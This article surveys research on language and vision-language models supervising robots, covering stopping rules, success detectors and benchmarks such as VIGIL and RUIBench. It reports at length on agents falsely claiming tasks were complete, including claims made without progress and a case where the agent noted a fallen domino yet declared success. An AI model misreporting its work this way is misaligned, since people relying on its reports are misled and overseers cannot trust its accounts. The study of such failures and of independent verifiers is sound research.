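Adding the robot's compass heading as text beside each image improved every model's navigation score in every configuration tested. A view from behind the robot helped less consistently, raising Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowering Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The models mainly lacked a reliable sense of direction, and a real robot can get its heading from its own sensors without an oracle.

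The team also ran informal trials on a real Go2. The robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it, and had to walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too early, which is a false completion claim if the model stopped because it judged the task complete. Some older models steered the robot past the table at an angle and reported that it was getting nearer when it was moving away. Under Grok 4.1 Fast, the robot headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

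No model managed a full loop of the office corridors. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that it had turned into a corridor and walked well along it, then planned its next turn from the wrong place. In another run, Opus 4.6 had a green mark in the centre of its camera view to help it judge alignment. It saw a small bin to the left of the mark and confidently reported that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

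These are single incidents with a few models that stronger ones have since replaced, but they show a kind of error that more frequent checking won't fix. The model processed every new image but interpreted the images to fit its earlier estimate of its position.

### Choosing the next instruction

Checking every motion is also slow. In Anthropic's tests, a language model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images, even without extended reasoning. Ai2, which developed MolmoAct, reports that one action call takes 6.7 seconds with that model and 0.18 seconds with its successor, MolmoAct 2. A supervisor that took 5 seconds per motion would take almost 30 times as long as MolmoAct 2 itself.

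Most systems therefore have the supervisor choose subtasks and leave the motions to the policy. In *AR-WAM* (2026), for example, the supervising agent draws a box around the target object in the camera image, and the policy receives only that box. If the agent judges that the subtask failed, it finds the object again and retries the policy, up to a fixed number of times.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind study by Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, examined which parts of such a system matter. In the study's loop, a planning model looks at the scene and writes one short command, such as "put the banana in the bowl". The VLA follows it until a stopping rule returns control to the planner, which looks again and writes the next command.

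The team varied five components one at a time: the planner, the VLA, the description of the scene, the memory of earlier steps and the stopping rule. The main tests used a simulated two-armed ALOHA robot at a table. They covered short tasks, long tasks that combine several skills, and reasoning tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting "the sourest fruit" in a bowl. Each category had five tasks with 200 trials each. For long tasks, four of the components had these effects:

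| Component | Lower-scoring choice | Higher-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, 47% | The same model with it, 52% |
| VLA | Smaller model, 41% | Larger model, 52% |
| Scene description | Camera image only, 39% | Image, text description and a list of which objects touch, 52% |
| Memory | The last three steps, 52% | A summary of ten earlier attempts at the task, 60% |

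A larger planner didn't help consistently, but the VLA had to be able to follow varied instructions. When Hu and colleagues trained the smaller VLA further on demonstrations from the same simulator, its score on long tasks fell from 41% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to the policy becoming less responsive to changes in wording, which matters because the supervisor controls the policy through instructions.

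The scene descriptions also add to CaP-X's finding that words can help more than raw images. A plain text description written by the model slightly lowered success on long tasks, from 39% to 36%. Adding the positions of boxes the model had drawn around the objects raised success to 48%. The list of touching objects worked best, but it was privileged information from the simulator. Descriptions seem to help when they contain facts the planner failed to extract from the image. In Anthropic's tests, likewise, replacing images with another model's descriptions helped older Claude models and slightly hurt Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

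Extended reasoning helped Hu and colleagues' planners on every type of task but made no major difference to the Claude models supervising MolmoAct. This is likely because reasoning is more useful for choosing the next subtask than for adjusting seven numbers.

### Deciding when a step is finished

Hu and colleagues' fifth component, the stopping rule, determines when the robot moves on from a command. They compared a fixed 8-second timer, a time limit the planner set in advance for each command, and a success detector. The detector was a vision-language model that judged whether the robot had completed the current command, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

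| Stopping rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's time limit | 72% | 44% | 72% |
| Fixed timer | 76% | 52% | 73% |
| Success detector | 75% | 57% | 81% |

The planner's time limits did worst, probably because a VLA may need one attempt or several to grasp the same object, which makes the time hard to predict. The timer gives the planner regular chances to look but doesn't detect success itself. Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of 4 to 8 seconds. With much longer intervals, the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps.

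The detector's lead is uncertain. The standard system scores 52.4% on long tasks in most of the paper's comparisons, but what appears to be the same system scores 58.2% in the comparison of memory lengths. If the higher figure is right, the detector had no advantage on long tasks. The detector's score on reasoning tasks also matches that of the best complete system to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

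The detector also had an oracle, the simulator's hidden state, which the team gave it to make it as accurate as possible. For example, its instructions for "pick up" required that the object touch the gripper and no longer touch the table, and the simulator provided both facts exactly.

The researchers then deliberately made the detector wrong in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. A 10% error rate did no harm. At higher rates, missed failures drastically lowered success, while false alarms lowered it only moderately.

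Repeated checking helps explain the difference. If the detector checks eight times while the arm works on a command, and each check has an independent 30% chance of wrongly reporting completion, there is a 94% chance that it stops the arm too early. The planner may then believe the report and go on to the next command. A 30% false-alarm rate usually delays the arm only briefly, because the next check will probably be correct.

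Hu and colleagues point out that this second result depends on errors being random. If a blocked view causes the same false alarm at every check, the command could run for a very long time, so the test probably understates the harm false alarms do in a real kitchen.

The real ALOHA robot had no access to hidden state, so its detector and scene descriptions used only camera images. Its task was to put fruits on plates of the same colour. Over five trials, the best system placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly. A simple system with a timer, no memory and no extended reasoning placed 9, and the VLA alone placed 3. The clearest result is the large gap between the VLA alone and either supervised system. The best system's three extra fruits can't be credited to the detector, because the two supervised systems differed in every component except the VLA.

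In the simulator, the simple system and the VLA alone both scored about 70% on short tasks. On long tasks, the simple system scored 41%, compared with 25% for the VLA. This fits Anthropic's results, since short tasks resemble those the VLA was trained on, so a supervisor can add little.

### Letting the policy try first

RoboDuo is designed to preserve what the policy can already do. A VLA first attempts the whole task without interruption, and a checker then judges whether the task is complete. A second VLA, which has learned short skills such as "move to and grasp the bowl", takes over only if the task is judged incomplete. It works through a list of steps that a language model wrote at the start, attempting each step up to three times, with a check after each attempt.

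RoboDuo makes its first check after the first vision-language-action model (VLA) has finished. If it misses a failure, the result is no worse than running the first VLA alone, because the run would have failed anyway. It can do harm only by raising a false alarm, which sends the second VLA to redo a finished task. By contrast, a supervisor that must approve each motion can spoil a run at any step.

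Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to write the list and do the checking. It learned to check from successful demonstrations alone, using images from before the end of a skill as examples of "not done" and later images as examples of "done". Unlike Guardian's developers, they didn't have to manufacture failures, but the checker probably saw few dropped or misplaced objects in training.

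The team tested two VLAs on four groups of LIBERO tasks, and the success rate didn't fall in any group. In the group with the longest tasks, it rose from 87.4% to 91.6% with X-VLA and from 93.6% to 96.2% with π0.5. π0.5 gained more when the researchers changed the tasks or moved the objects. Its average success rate over eight such conditions rose from 32% to 39%, and to 41.5% when GPT-6 Astra replaced the small model as both planner and checker.

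On a real two-armed robot that had to put four fruits in a basket, successes rose from 11 to 16 in 30 trials. GPT-6 Astra judged the grasps and counted the fruits in the basket from camera images, and a separate program monitored the gripper. Wang and colleagues call these differences indicative because each of the three layouts had only ten trials per method. They also note that the completion check's accuracy limits the possible gain, since the second VLA cannot repair a failure that the checker misses.

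### Gemini Robotics-ER: from snapshots to video

Google sells a model built for this supervising role, Gemini Robotics-ER (short for "embodied reasoning"). It plans the task and calls a VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot might call a search engine.

Graesser and Xu (2026), announcing the April version in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe success detection as the basis for choosing whether to retry a failed attempt or go on to the next stage. They list blocked views, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions among the difficulties. Version 1.6 can combine views from several cameras, such as one overhead and one on the wrist. In their example, it uses multiple views to judge when a blue pen is in a black pen holder.

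Version 1.6 scored higher at success detection than version 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with one camera view and with several. The single-camera and multi-camera tests used different examples, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the extra cameras help. These tests didn't use "agentic vision", in which the model zooms in on an image and runs code to measure details in it. Agentic vision raised the model's accuracy at reading gauges and other instruments from 86% to 93%, and it might also help with questions such as whether a peg is fully inserted.

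Version 2 followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it detects success and failure from video instead of still images, so it can catch spills and slips as they happen. It also keeps reasoning while the robot moves. They tested it as a supervisor with a real VLA, a simulated one and a person operating the robot remotely, and it beat version 1.6 in all three settings. A skilled operator rarely fumbles a command, so most failures in the test with a person should be the supervisor's.

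Two further scores measure how well the model follows a task over time. In the first, progress classification, the model watches a video and judges whether the task is 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% complete at the end. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more than the other models Google tested. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

This score doesn't show how far off the wrong answers were. The bands also can't separate "finished" from "nearly finished". In one of Google's examples, a robot tightens a light bulb, and the top band could include both a fully tight bulb and one that needs one more turn.

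The second score, for moment finding, is more relevant to that question. The model has to identify when a key event happens, such as a cup becoming full. ER 2 scored 91.3% for accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error hardly matters when the robot has put a tomato on a shelf, but if it is pouring coffee at 40 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 38 millilitres to a full cup.

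Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, shows how to ask for such a judgement. The sample program uploads a recording and asks for the time when the task was successfully completed, or an empty answer if it never was. Without the empty answer, the model would have to name a time even if the robot had failed. With a full recording, the model can also use what happened afterwards, such as the robot letting go of the cup and moving away, but during a live task it has to decide before it sees any of that.

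Neither score gives a missed-failure rate or a false-alarm rate, so they can't be put into the retry formula or compared with Guardian's 24% and 9%. A model could accurately locate the moment of success in videos of completed tasks and still accept many failed attempts as successes.

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside the July models. It measures whether the supervising model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A person who answers is an oracle, but the robot consults one only when its own evidence is insufficient. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

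## VIGIL: doing a task versus knowing that it is done

Most of the tests described so far measure only how often a robot reaches its goal. VIGIL, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, separately scores how often the robot reaches its goal and how often it recognizes that it has.

### How an episode works

A vision-language model controls a simulated robot in AI2-THOR, the household simulator also used for LLaMAR. At each step it receives the instruction, one image from the robot's camera and the text of up to 20 earlier turns. It gets no map, object list or action-success signal, so after trying to open a fridge, it has to check the next image to see whether the door moved. LLaMAR's loop, as Nayak and colleagues describe it, uses feedback on every action.

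The agent can move, look up or down, act on whatever is at a chosen point in the image, or report. A report contains a status, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", and a short justification. Reporting ends the episode, and a program then compares the status with the simulator's hidden state. The episode also ends if the agent reaches the step limit, which is 5 to 40 steps depending on the task, or issues too many invalid commands.

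Each episode receives two scores:

- W is 1 if the world is in the goal state at the end, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent ended with a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over many episodes, W is the share of tasks the agent completes, and B is the share it both completes and correctly reports. W − B is the share it completes but does not correctly report.

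Suppose the task is to turn on a lamp:

| What the agent does | Lamp at the end | Report | W | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into a table until its steps run out | Off | None | 0 | 0 |
| Turns on the lamp, then wanders around until its steps run out | On | None | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches for the lamp from too far away and assumes it worked | Off | "success" | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches for the lamp from too far away and admits failure | Off | "fail" | 0 | 0 |
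| Turns on the lamp, sees the light and stops | On | "success" | 1 | 1 |

Only the wandering agent adds to the gap between the two scores. The agent that falsely claims success and the one that admits failure both score 0 on each measure, though the difference would matter a great deal to someone waiting for the light.

A small gap therefore doesn't show that an agent's reports are reliable. An agent that reported "success" at the first step of every lamp episode would have no gap, because it would never turn on a lamp without reporting success. The gap also can't be larger than W, so an agent that rarely finishes a task will have a small one. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues also count false reports and episodes that end without a report.

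### Twenty models, 1,000 episodes

The benchmark has eight types of task with 125 episodes each. In the four short types, the agent clicks on a visible object, walks up to one, finds one that is out of view, or reports whether something is on or off, or open or closed. The other four are longer and combine these skills. For example, the agent may have to find an object and then operate it, or clear an obstacle first.

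Chen and colleagues compared 20 models, seven of which are in the table. The last column, calculated from their counts, leaves out tasks that ask only for an object's state, because "success" is never the right answer for those tasks.

| Model | W | B | Gap in points | Goal reached, no report | False claims of success | Claims of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 4 | 225 | 67% |
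| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 8.9 | 72 | 165 | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 17 | 353 | 43% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 201 | 49 | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 | 166 | 153 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 4 | 302 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 15 | 650 | 19% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL3.5-38B completed 399 tasks and made no report in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept navigating. More than half of its gap came from the two simplest task types, clicking on a visible object and walking up to one, so long or confusing tasks can't be the main reason it failed to stop.

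Doubao-Seed-1.8's claims of success were less reliable than InternVL3.5-38B's. Doubao-Seed-1.8 claimed success falsely 353 times, more often than it did so correctly. InternVL3.5-38B seldom claimed success, but about two thirds of its claims were true, which is as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. B does not penalize a false claim, except that the model loses the chance to keep trying. Chen and colleagues calculated that B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1% if every InternVL3.5-38B episode had ended with an automatic "success", whatever the state of the room.

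Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem to InternVL3.5-38B. It reported success in 92% of the episodes where it hadn't reached the goal, and 88% of these false claims came when it had made no measurable progress, not even a step closer to the target. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined this closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims came without measurable progress. The researchers can't tell whether the models misjudged the scene or just used the report to end the episode.

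Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on both scores, claimed success in 225 of the 423 episodes where it didn't reach the goal. Its gap of 1.3 points shows that it nearly always reported the tasks it finished, but someone relying on its reports would have been misled about a third of the time.

Agents that correctly reported reaching the goal usually did so quickly, with an average delay of 0.9 to 1.9 steps across the ten models. A larger step limit would therefore probably not have helped the agents that reached the goal but moved on without reporting it.

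The state-checking tasks test judgement and require almost no action. In one episode, the robot starts in front of a closed microwave and has to report whether it is open. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered "closed", but Doubao-Seed-1.8 saw the same image and answered "open". Claude Sonnet 4 turned away, found what it took to be the microwave and answered "closed". Its answer was correct but earned no credit, because W in these tasks requires the right object to be in view at the end.

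These tasks also make W overstate how much the robot gets done, because they only require it to keep looking at something. They supplied about 9 of Claude Sonnet 4's 25 points. A low B can also result from answering in the wrong format. RoboBrain2.5-4B kept the object in view in 94.4% of state-checking episodes but scored a B of zero, because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of giving the state.

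The patterns held when the team repeated the test with 20 open-weight configurations. They also removed two prompt warnings against claiming success just because a scene looked plausible. This changed W by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8, and the models that had failed to report still failed to do so.

### Telling the agent that it is stuck

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents report badly because they waste steps walking into furniture and never get a fair chance to judge the result. They added two yes-or-no signals after each action. One showed whether the agent had tried to use an object from too far away, and the other whether something had blocked its path. Neither showed whether the task was complete. The simulator supplied both signals, which makes it an oracle here, but a real robot could often get similar information from its own joints and motors.

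The table gives the change in percentage points for six of the ten models tested:

| Model | W | B | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

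The first three models and Qwen3.5-27B finished more tasks and reported finishing them. B rose by no more than 3 points for the other six. Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution doesn't fix reporting in models whose reports didn't already depend on the state of the world.

The evidence for this is strongest for InternVL3.5-38B. It bumped into things 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it failed to report finished tasks about as often as before. Its gap was 22.5 points, so it could have gained a lot just by reporting the tasks it was already finishing. The result is weaker evidence for several of the other models, because the signals hardly helped them finish tasks either. A model that completes only 3% more tasks can't gain much in B from reporting the new ones.

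Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, and it kept working for longer, from 6.8 steps per episode to 10.8. B barely changed because withholding a false claim or admitting failure does not raise it, but a person in the house would probably consider the result an improvement.

A much smaller comparison with a newer model is consistent with the Gemini result. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *WorldLeague*, ran GPT-6.1 Sol twice on one simulated placement task. With full feedback on its actions, the model finished and declared the task complete at its 41st decision. When they hid the feedback, the placement was still unconfirmed at the limit of 52 decisions. With only one run in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

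### What stronger models do

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the newest models in VIGIL from early 2026. Much stronger models have followed, so the scores don't show what current models can do. *CodeActionBench*, a September 2026 benchmark by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, gives some idea. Its agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot and finish by claiming success or failure, but they never see the result of the hidden check. Unlike VIGIL's agents, they learn whether each motion finished and whether the gripper touched something.

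GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and reported success in 54 of them. Of its 20 failures, it reported 14, claimed success in 3 and ran out of time or tool calls before making a claim in the other 3. About 95% of its success claims were true. Claude Opus 5, in its better configuration, reported 36 of its 37 successes but also claimed success in 13 of its 38 failures. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of 75 attempts, nearly always because it reached a limit first.

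The strongest of these agents almost always recognised success, and most of their remaining errors were in judging failed attempts. Harder tasks expose more of these errors. On WorldLeague's 60 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that eight models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, declared themselves done in 279 episodes but had met the goal in only 41 of them. Bai, Zeng and colleagues found in *RUIBench* (2026) that the newest agents also often claim success despite visible failures.

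*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents that cites VIGIL's results, proposes having a separate check decide whether a task is done, one that the working agent can't alter. For software, this check can often be an exact test. A household robot would need a second verifier that depends on the same cameras, and any failures that verifier missed would still get through.

### Policies that carry on with an empty hand

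A VLA usually reports nothing, but it can still behave as if it had succeeded. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, first released in January 2026) calls this false completion and defines it as a case where the policy's motions have settled as they would at the end of a task, but the camera images show that the goal is unmet. The term also covers a policy that drops an object and goes on to the placing motion anyway.

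They suspected that policies rely too heavily on proprioception, or body readings. To test this, they had a real arm running π0, an earlier version of π0.5, pick up a cup and put it in a box. In 50 trials they closed the gripper too early, near the cup but not around it. The arm's readings then resembled those of a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup still standing there. They repeated the trials with the body readings set to zero:

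| Input to the policy | Carried on to the box | Went back for the cup | Success in normal trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body readings | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Images only | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

Body readings caused much of the problem but not all of it, since the policy still carried on in a third of the trials without them. Removing them is a poor remedy because the robot then fails more often at ordinary work. The increase in failures was smaller on the standard LIBERO tasks, where success fell from 94.2% to 90.5%.

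The readings themselves may not have been misleading, since OpenRUA's agents detect empty grasps from the gap between the fingers. But π0 had learned from successful demonstrations, which did little to train it to recognize an empty grasp.

ReViP keeps the body readings and strengthens the visual information. A separate vision-language model, the observer, looks at the whole scene before each short stretch of motion. It lists the relevant evidence, such as that the cream cheese is not in the gripper, and works out the current stage of the task. The system turns the observer's internal representation of this answer into a set of numbers that adjust the policy's own visual and language features:

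P′ = P + α(γ ⊙ P + β)

Here P stands for the original features and P′ for the adjusted ones. The observer's output determines γ, which scales each feature, and β, which shifts it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The policy learns the overall strength α during training. If α were zero, the observer would have no effect. The observer doesn't approve or reject anything, so ReViP has no separate verifier that could raise a false alarm and force a retry.

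For their benchmark, Li and colleagues changed eight LIBERO tasks so that repeating the demonstrated movements would fail. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after a grasp, so the object falls. In two, the target swaps places with a similar object, such as butter with cream cheese. In the last, both the target and its destination are in new places.

| Policy | Dropped objects | Swapped objects | New layout | All eight tasks |
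|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 38% | 15% | 70% | 36% |
| π0-FAST | 37% | 40% | 84% | 44% |
| ReViP, small observer | 62% | 37% | 84% | 59% |
| ReViP, large observer | 65% | 39% | 88% | 62% |

The reported gain of 26 points compares π0 with the version with the large observer, which is about 24 times the size of the small one. The small observer provides most of the benefit. Nearly all of ReViP's lead over π0-FAST comes from dropped objects, and π0-FAST did slightly better on swapped ones. When the team fixed α at zero, success on the drop tasks was 38.6%, about the same as for π0, so the observer's information seems to produce the gain there.

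On the real arm, ReViP recovered from a dropped cup or toy and finished the task in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for π0. Adding the observer to the newer π0.5 raised its score on the simulated drop tasks from 54% to 68%.

These are all success rates. A policy that notices a dropped bottle but fumbles the second grasp scores the same as one that never notices, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often false completion occurs. The cup experiment measures something close to that, but Li and colleagues didn't report the same experiment with ReViP.

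A robot also shouldn't always trust its cameras over its body. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested policies with faulty cameras. When the wrist camera went dark, π0.5 succeeded 21.3% of the time with body readings and never without them. When that camera froze on an old image, which still looks like evidence, success stayed near zero with or without body readings.

Another design uses each kind of evidence for a different purpose. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), the robot checks its work when body readings from the arm and gripper suggest that it has grasped or released something. A vision-language model then judges from the camera image whether, for example, the soda can is in the trash can. If the model doesn't confirm this, the VLA keeps trying until it reaches a time limit.

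## RUIBench: claims of success after visible failures

RUIBench, which Bai and colleagues released in November 2026, tests two recent coding agents on harder physical tasks than VIGIL's. The agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each controls a robot by calling commands and has to decide for itself when a task is finished.

RUIBench has 30 tasks in five groups of six. The groups cover general knowledge (solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle), learning from an example (building a toy house from a picture), exploration (finding a fake coin with a balance), reacting to moving things (loading a train as it passes) and precise contact (inserting a graphics card). Many tasks have rules. In the Tower of Hanoi every move has to be legal, and in a treasure hunt the robot may lift only one of four shells.

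The agent receives an instruction, any hints a human operator would get, colour and depth images, and readings of the robot's joints and gripper. An object detector and the depth images supply positions, with errors of 0.5 to 0.7 centimetres. The agent isn't shown the simulator's exact positions or told whether the task succeeded. The episode ends only when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of turns or time, even if it has already reached the goal. In simulation, the scene keeps changing while the model reasons, and each reply counts as a fixed 8 seconds.

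### Thirteen ways to control the same robot

The benchmark mainly compares interfaces, meaning the sets of commands an agent can use. There are six kinds of command, from setting joint angles to calling a whole skill such as "pick". With each kind, the agent either gives one action per arm in each reply and then gets new images, or writes a Python program that can combine several actions and look at the scene between them. This makes twelve interfaces, and a thirteenth lets the agent use any command in either form. Everything else stays the same across the interfaces.

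The table gives success rates in simulation, with 150 episodes behind each figure except the averages:

| What a command specifies | Claude Code, single actions | Claude Code, programs | Codex, single actions | Codex, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 66% | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| A movement from the current position | 63% | 81% | 66% | 70% |
| A number of fixed-size steps | 45% | 73% | 72% | 68% |
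| A target position and orientation | 75% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| A point in the camera image | 61% | 79% | 64% | 74% |
| A whole skill | 73% | 69% | 74% | 75% |
| Average | 64% | 75% | 70% | 73% |

Changing only the interface therefore raised Claude Code's success rate from 45% to 81%. When the agents could choose their commands freely, Claude Code succeeded 77% of the time and Codex 81%.

Programs helped Claude Code more than Codex because the two used them differently. Claude Code's programs averaged 3.3 actions, and 54% of the programs looked at the scene again after acting. Codex's typical program was a single line, so it was much like a single action.

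### Programs on a real arm

Bai and colleagues also ran five of the tasks, one from each group, on a real Franka arm. They tested two agents with each of 13 interfaces on five layouts per task, for a total of 650 episodes, and a human operator judged each episode.

| | Simulation, same five tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single actions | 67% | 42% |
| Claude Code, programs | 90% | 36% |
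| Codex, single actions | 73% | 60% |
| Codex, programs | 73% | 56% |

Claude Code's programs led single actions by 23 points in simulation but trailed them by six points in the real tests. Each real figure covers 150 episodes, so the six-point gap is nine episodes and could be chance. The result shows that the programs lost their advantage, but it doesn't show that single actions are better. The simulated figures are even less certain because each covers only 30 episodes.

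On the real arm, grasps slipped, and the two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by 1.5 centimetres. In successful runs, the agent often put an object down, looked at it and nudged it. One task requires the agent to stand dominoes in a row so that they topple in a chain. Claude Code built a working chain in 27 replies using single actions, but when it used a program on the same layout, it ended the episode after 5 replies and only one domino fell. Bai and colleagues also describe a Claude Code program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, followed by a false claim that the task was complete.

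A program can include the missing checks. In a game of Simon Says, the target moves while the model is reasoning. Codex's programs for pointing at the image kept looking for the target as they ran and succeeded on all five layouts.

### One episode in four or five

The false-claim figures come from the simulator, where each agent ran every task once with every interface, for 390 episodes in all. Claude Code declared the task complete in 94.6% of its episodes, and 26.0% of those claims were false, or 24.6 false claims per 100 episodes. Codex declared the task complete in 91.8% of its episodes, and 21.8% of those claims were false, or 20.0 per 100 episodes.

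The published percentages also determine the underlying counts:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, success claimed | 273 | 280 |
| Goal reached, no claim | 0 | 0 |
| Goal missed, success claimed | 96 | 78 |
| Goal missed, no claim | 21 | 32 |
| Share of failures that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |

When the agents were wrong about completion, they always falsely claimed success. Neither ever reached the goal without reporting it, so both would have a gap of zero between VIGIL's two scores, which separate doing a task from reporting it.

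An agent that declared every episode complete without checking anything would make one false claim per failure, or 30 per 100 episodes at Claude Code's success rate and 28 at Codex's. Compared with that baseline, Claude Code's own judgement prevented only about 5 false claims per 100 episodes, and Codex's only about 8.

High rates like these also occur in software. *AppWorld* tests agents on operating personal apps and checks the results in a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, among agent types that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on that test.

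The share of failures that end in a false claim can be misleading on its own. In a separate test, Claude Code used three of the six kinds of command in three ways: as single actions, as sequences that ran without looking at the scene, and as full programs. There were 90 episodes of each:

| | Single actions | Sequences without looking | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 52 | 59 | 68 |
| Failures | 38 | 31 | 22 |
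| Failures claimed as successes | 27 | 24 | 19 |
| Share of failures claimed | 71% | 77% | 86% |

With programs, the agent's reports would have misled someone relying on them 19 times instead of 27, because far fewer episodes failed. Programs did make the reports worse by the measure in the table's last row, but the remaining failures may have been harder to recognise.

### A second judge with the same images

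An agent might falsely claim success because its cameras didn't show the failure. To test this, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to judge whether the task had succeeded from the last images the agent had received before its claim. GPT-6 Astra also received the instruction and any hint, but not the agent's plan, actions or closing message.

The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims. Codex and the judge both run on GPT-6 Astra, so the same model usually recognised the failure when it started afresh with the same pictures.

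In one domino episode, Codex wrote that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that "one blue domino fell during handling", then declared the task complete. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino left no continuous chain. In a chess task where Codex had to capture a king with a knight, it reported that the knight was lying sideways but still claimed success. The judge noted that the knight wasn't on the king's square. In the domino case at least, Codex had noticed the problem but hadn't concluded that it had missed the goal.

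Most of the false claims came without another look at the scene (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). These percentages appear to cover only the false claims that the judge caught. They fit 23 of 33 caught claims for Claude Code and 35 of 38 for Codex, and each agent made 47 false claims in total. Even without looking again, the agents already had the evidence, because the system returned new pictures after every reply that moved an arm. In the other 13 cases, they looked again and still made a false claim.

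The study doesn't show why a fresh start helps. The judge had a narrower task, and it couldn't be influenced by a long record of apparently successful steps. Leaving out the agent's own account probably matters too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that models judging software agents took confident closing language as evidence of success, and that the agents tended to use their written reasoning to justify calling a task complete instead of checking whether it was.

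The judge's results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six whose outcomes are hard to see in a final picture, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, because the judge rejected many true completions on them. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed in these episodes. If the count of 47 is right, the excluded tasks account for 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78. The judge would then have caught about a third of all Claude Code's false claims and half of Codex's. It either missed the others or wasn't tested on them.

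The judge would be a useful verifier on the 23 tasks. By the formula for a fallible check, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3.2 for Claude Code (0.954/0.298) and by 5.2 for Codex (0.987/0.191). If three quarters of an agent's claims were true, a multiplier of 3.2 would make 91% of the accepted claims true. But the team ran the judge only afterwards, so the agents couldn't act on its verdicts, and the test can't measure how many failures they would have repaired.

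Other tasks may be harder to judge. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's, compared with 0.77 for the best detector in *FailBench*, which tested older models on different tasks. *FailBench* also found that models tended to judge "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and that more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the images to the region that decided the outcome helped a little, correcting 223 of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

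Cropping can't add detail that the camera never recorded. In RUIBench's T-shirt task, a two-centimetre misalignment covers only about eight pixels.

### Checking each grasp and placement

Bai and colleagues also tried checking the work earlier, by adding automatic checks after each grasp and placement, similar to PLanAR's predicate checks. Their checks use only camera measurements and the robot's own readings, so they need no oracle.

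The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. Agreement was higher for grasps (97.3%) than for placements (80.0%). The checks also agreed with 94.5% of 524 simulator records.

The team compared three versions, with 60 episodes each:

| Version | Successes | Failures | Failures claimed as successes | Share of failures claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
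| Report failed actions to the agent | 44 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report them and retry automatically | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

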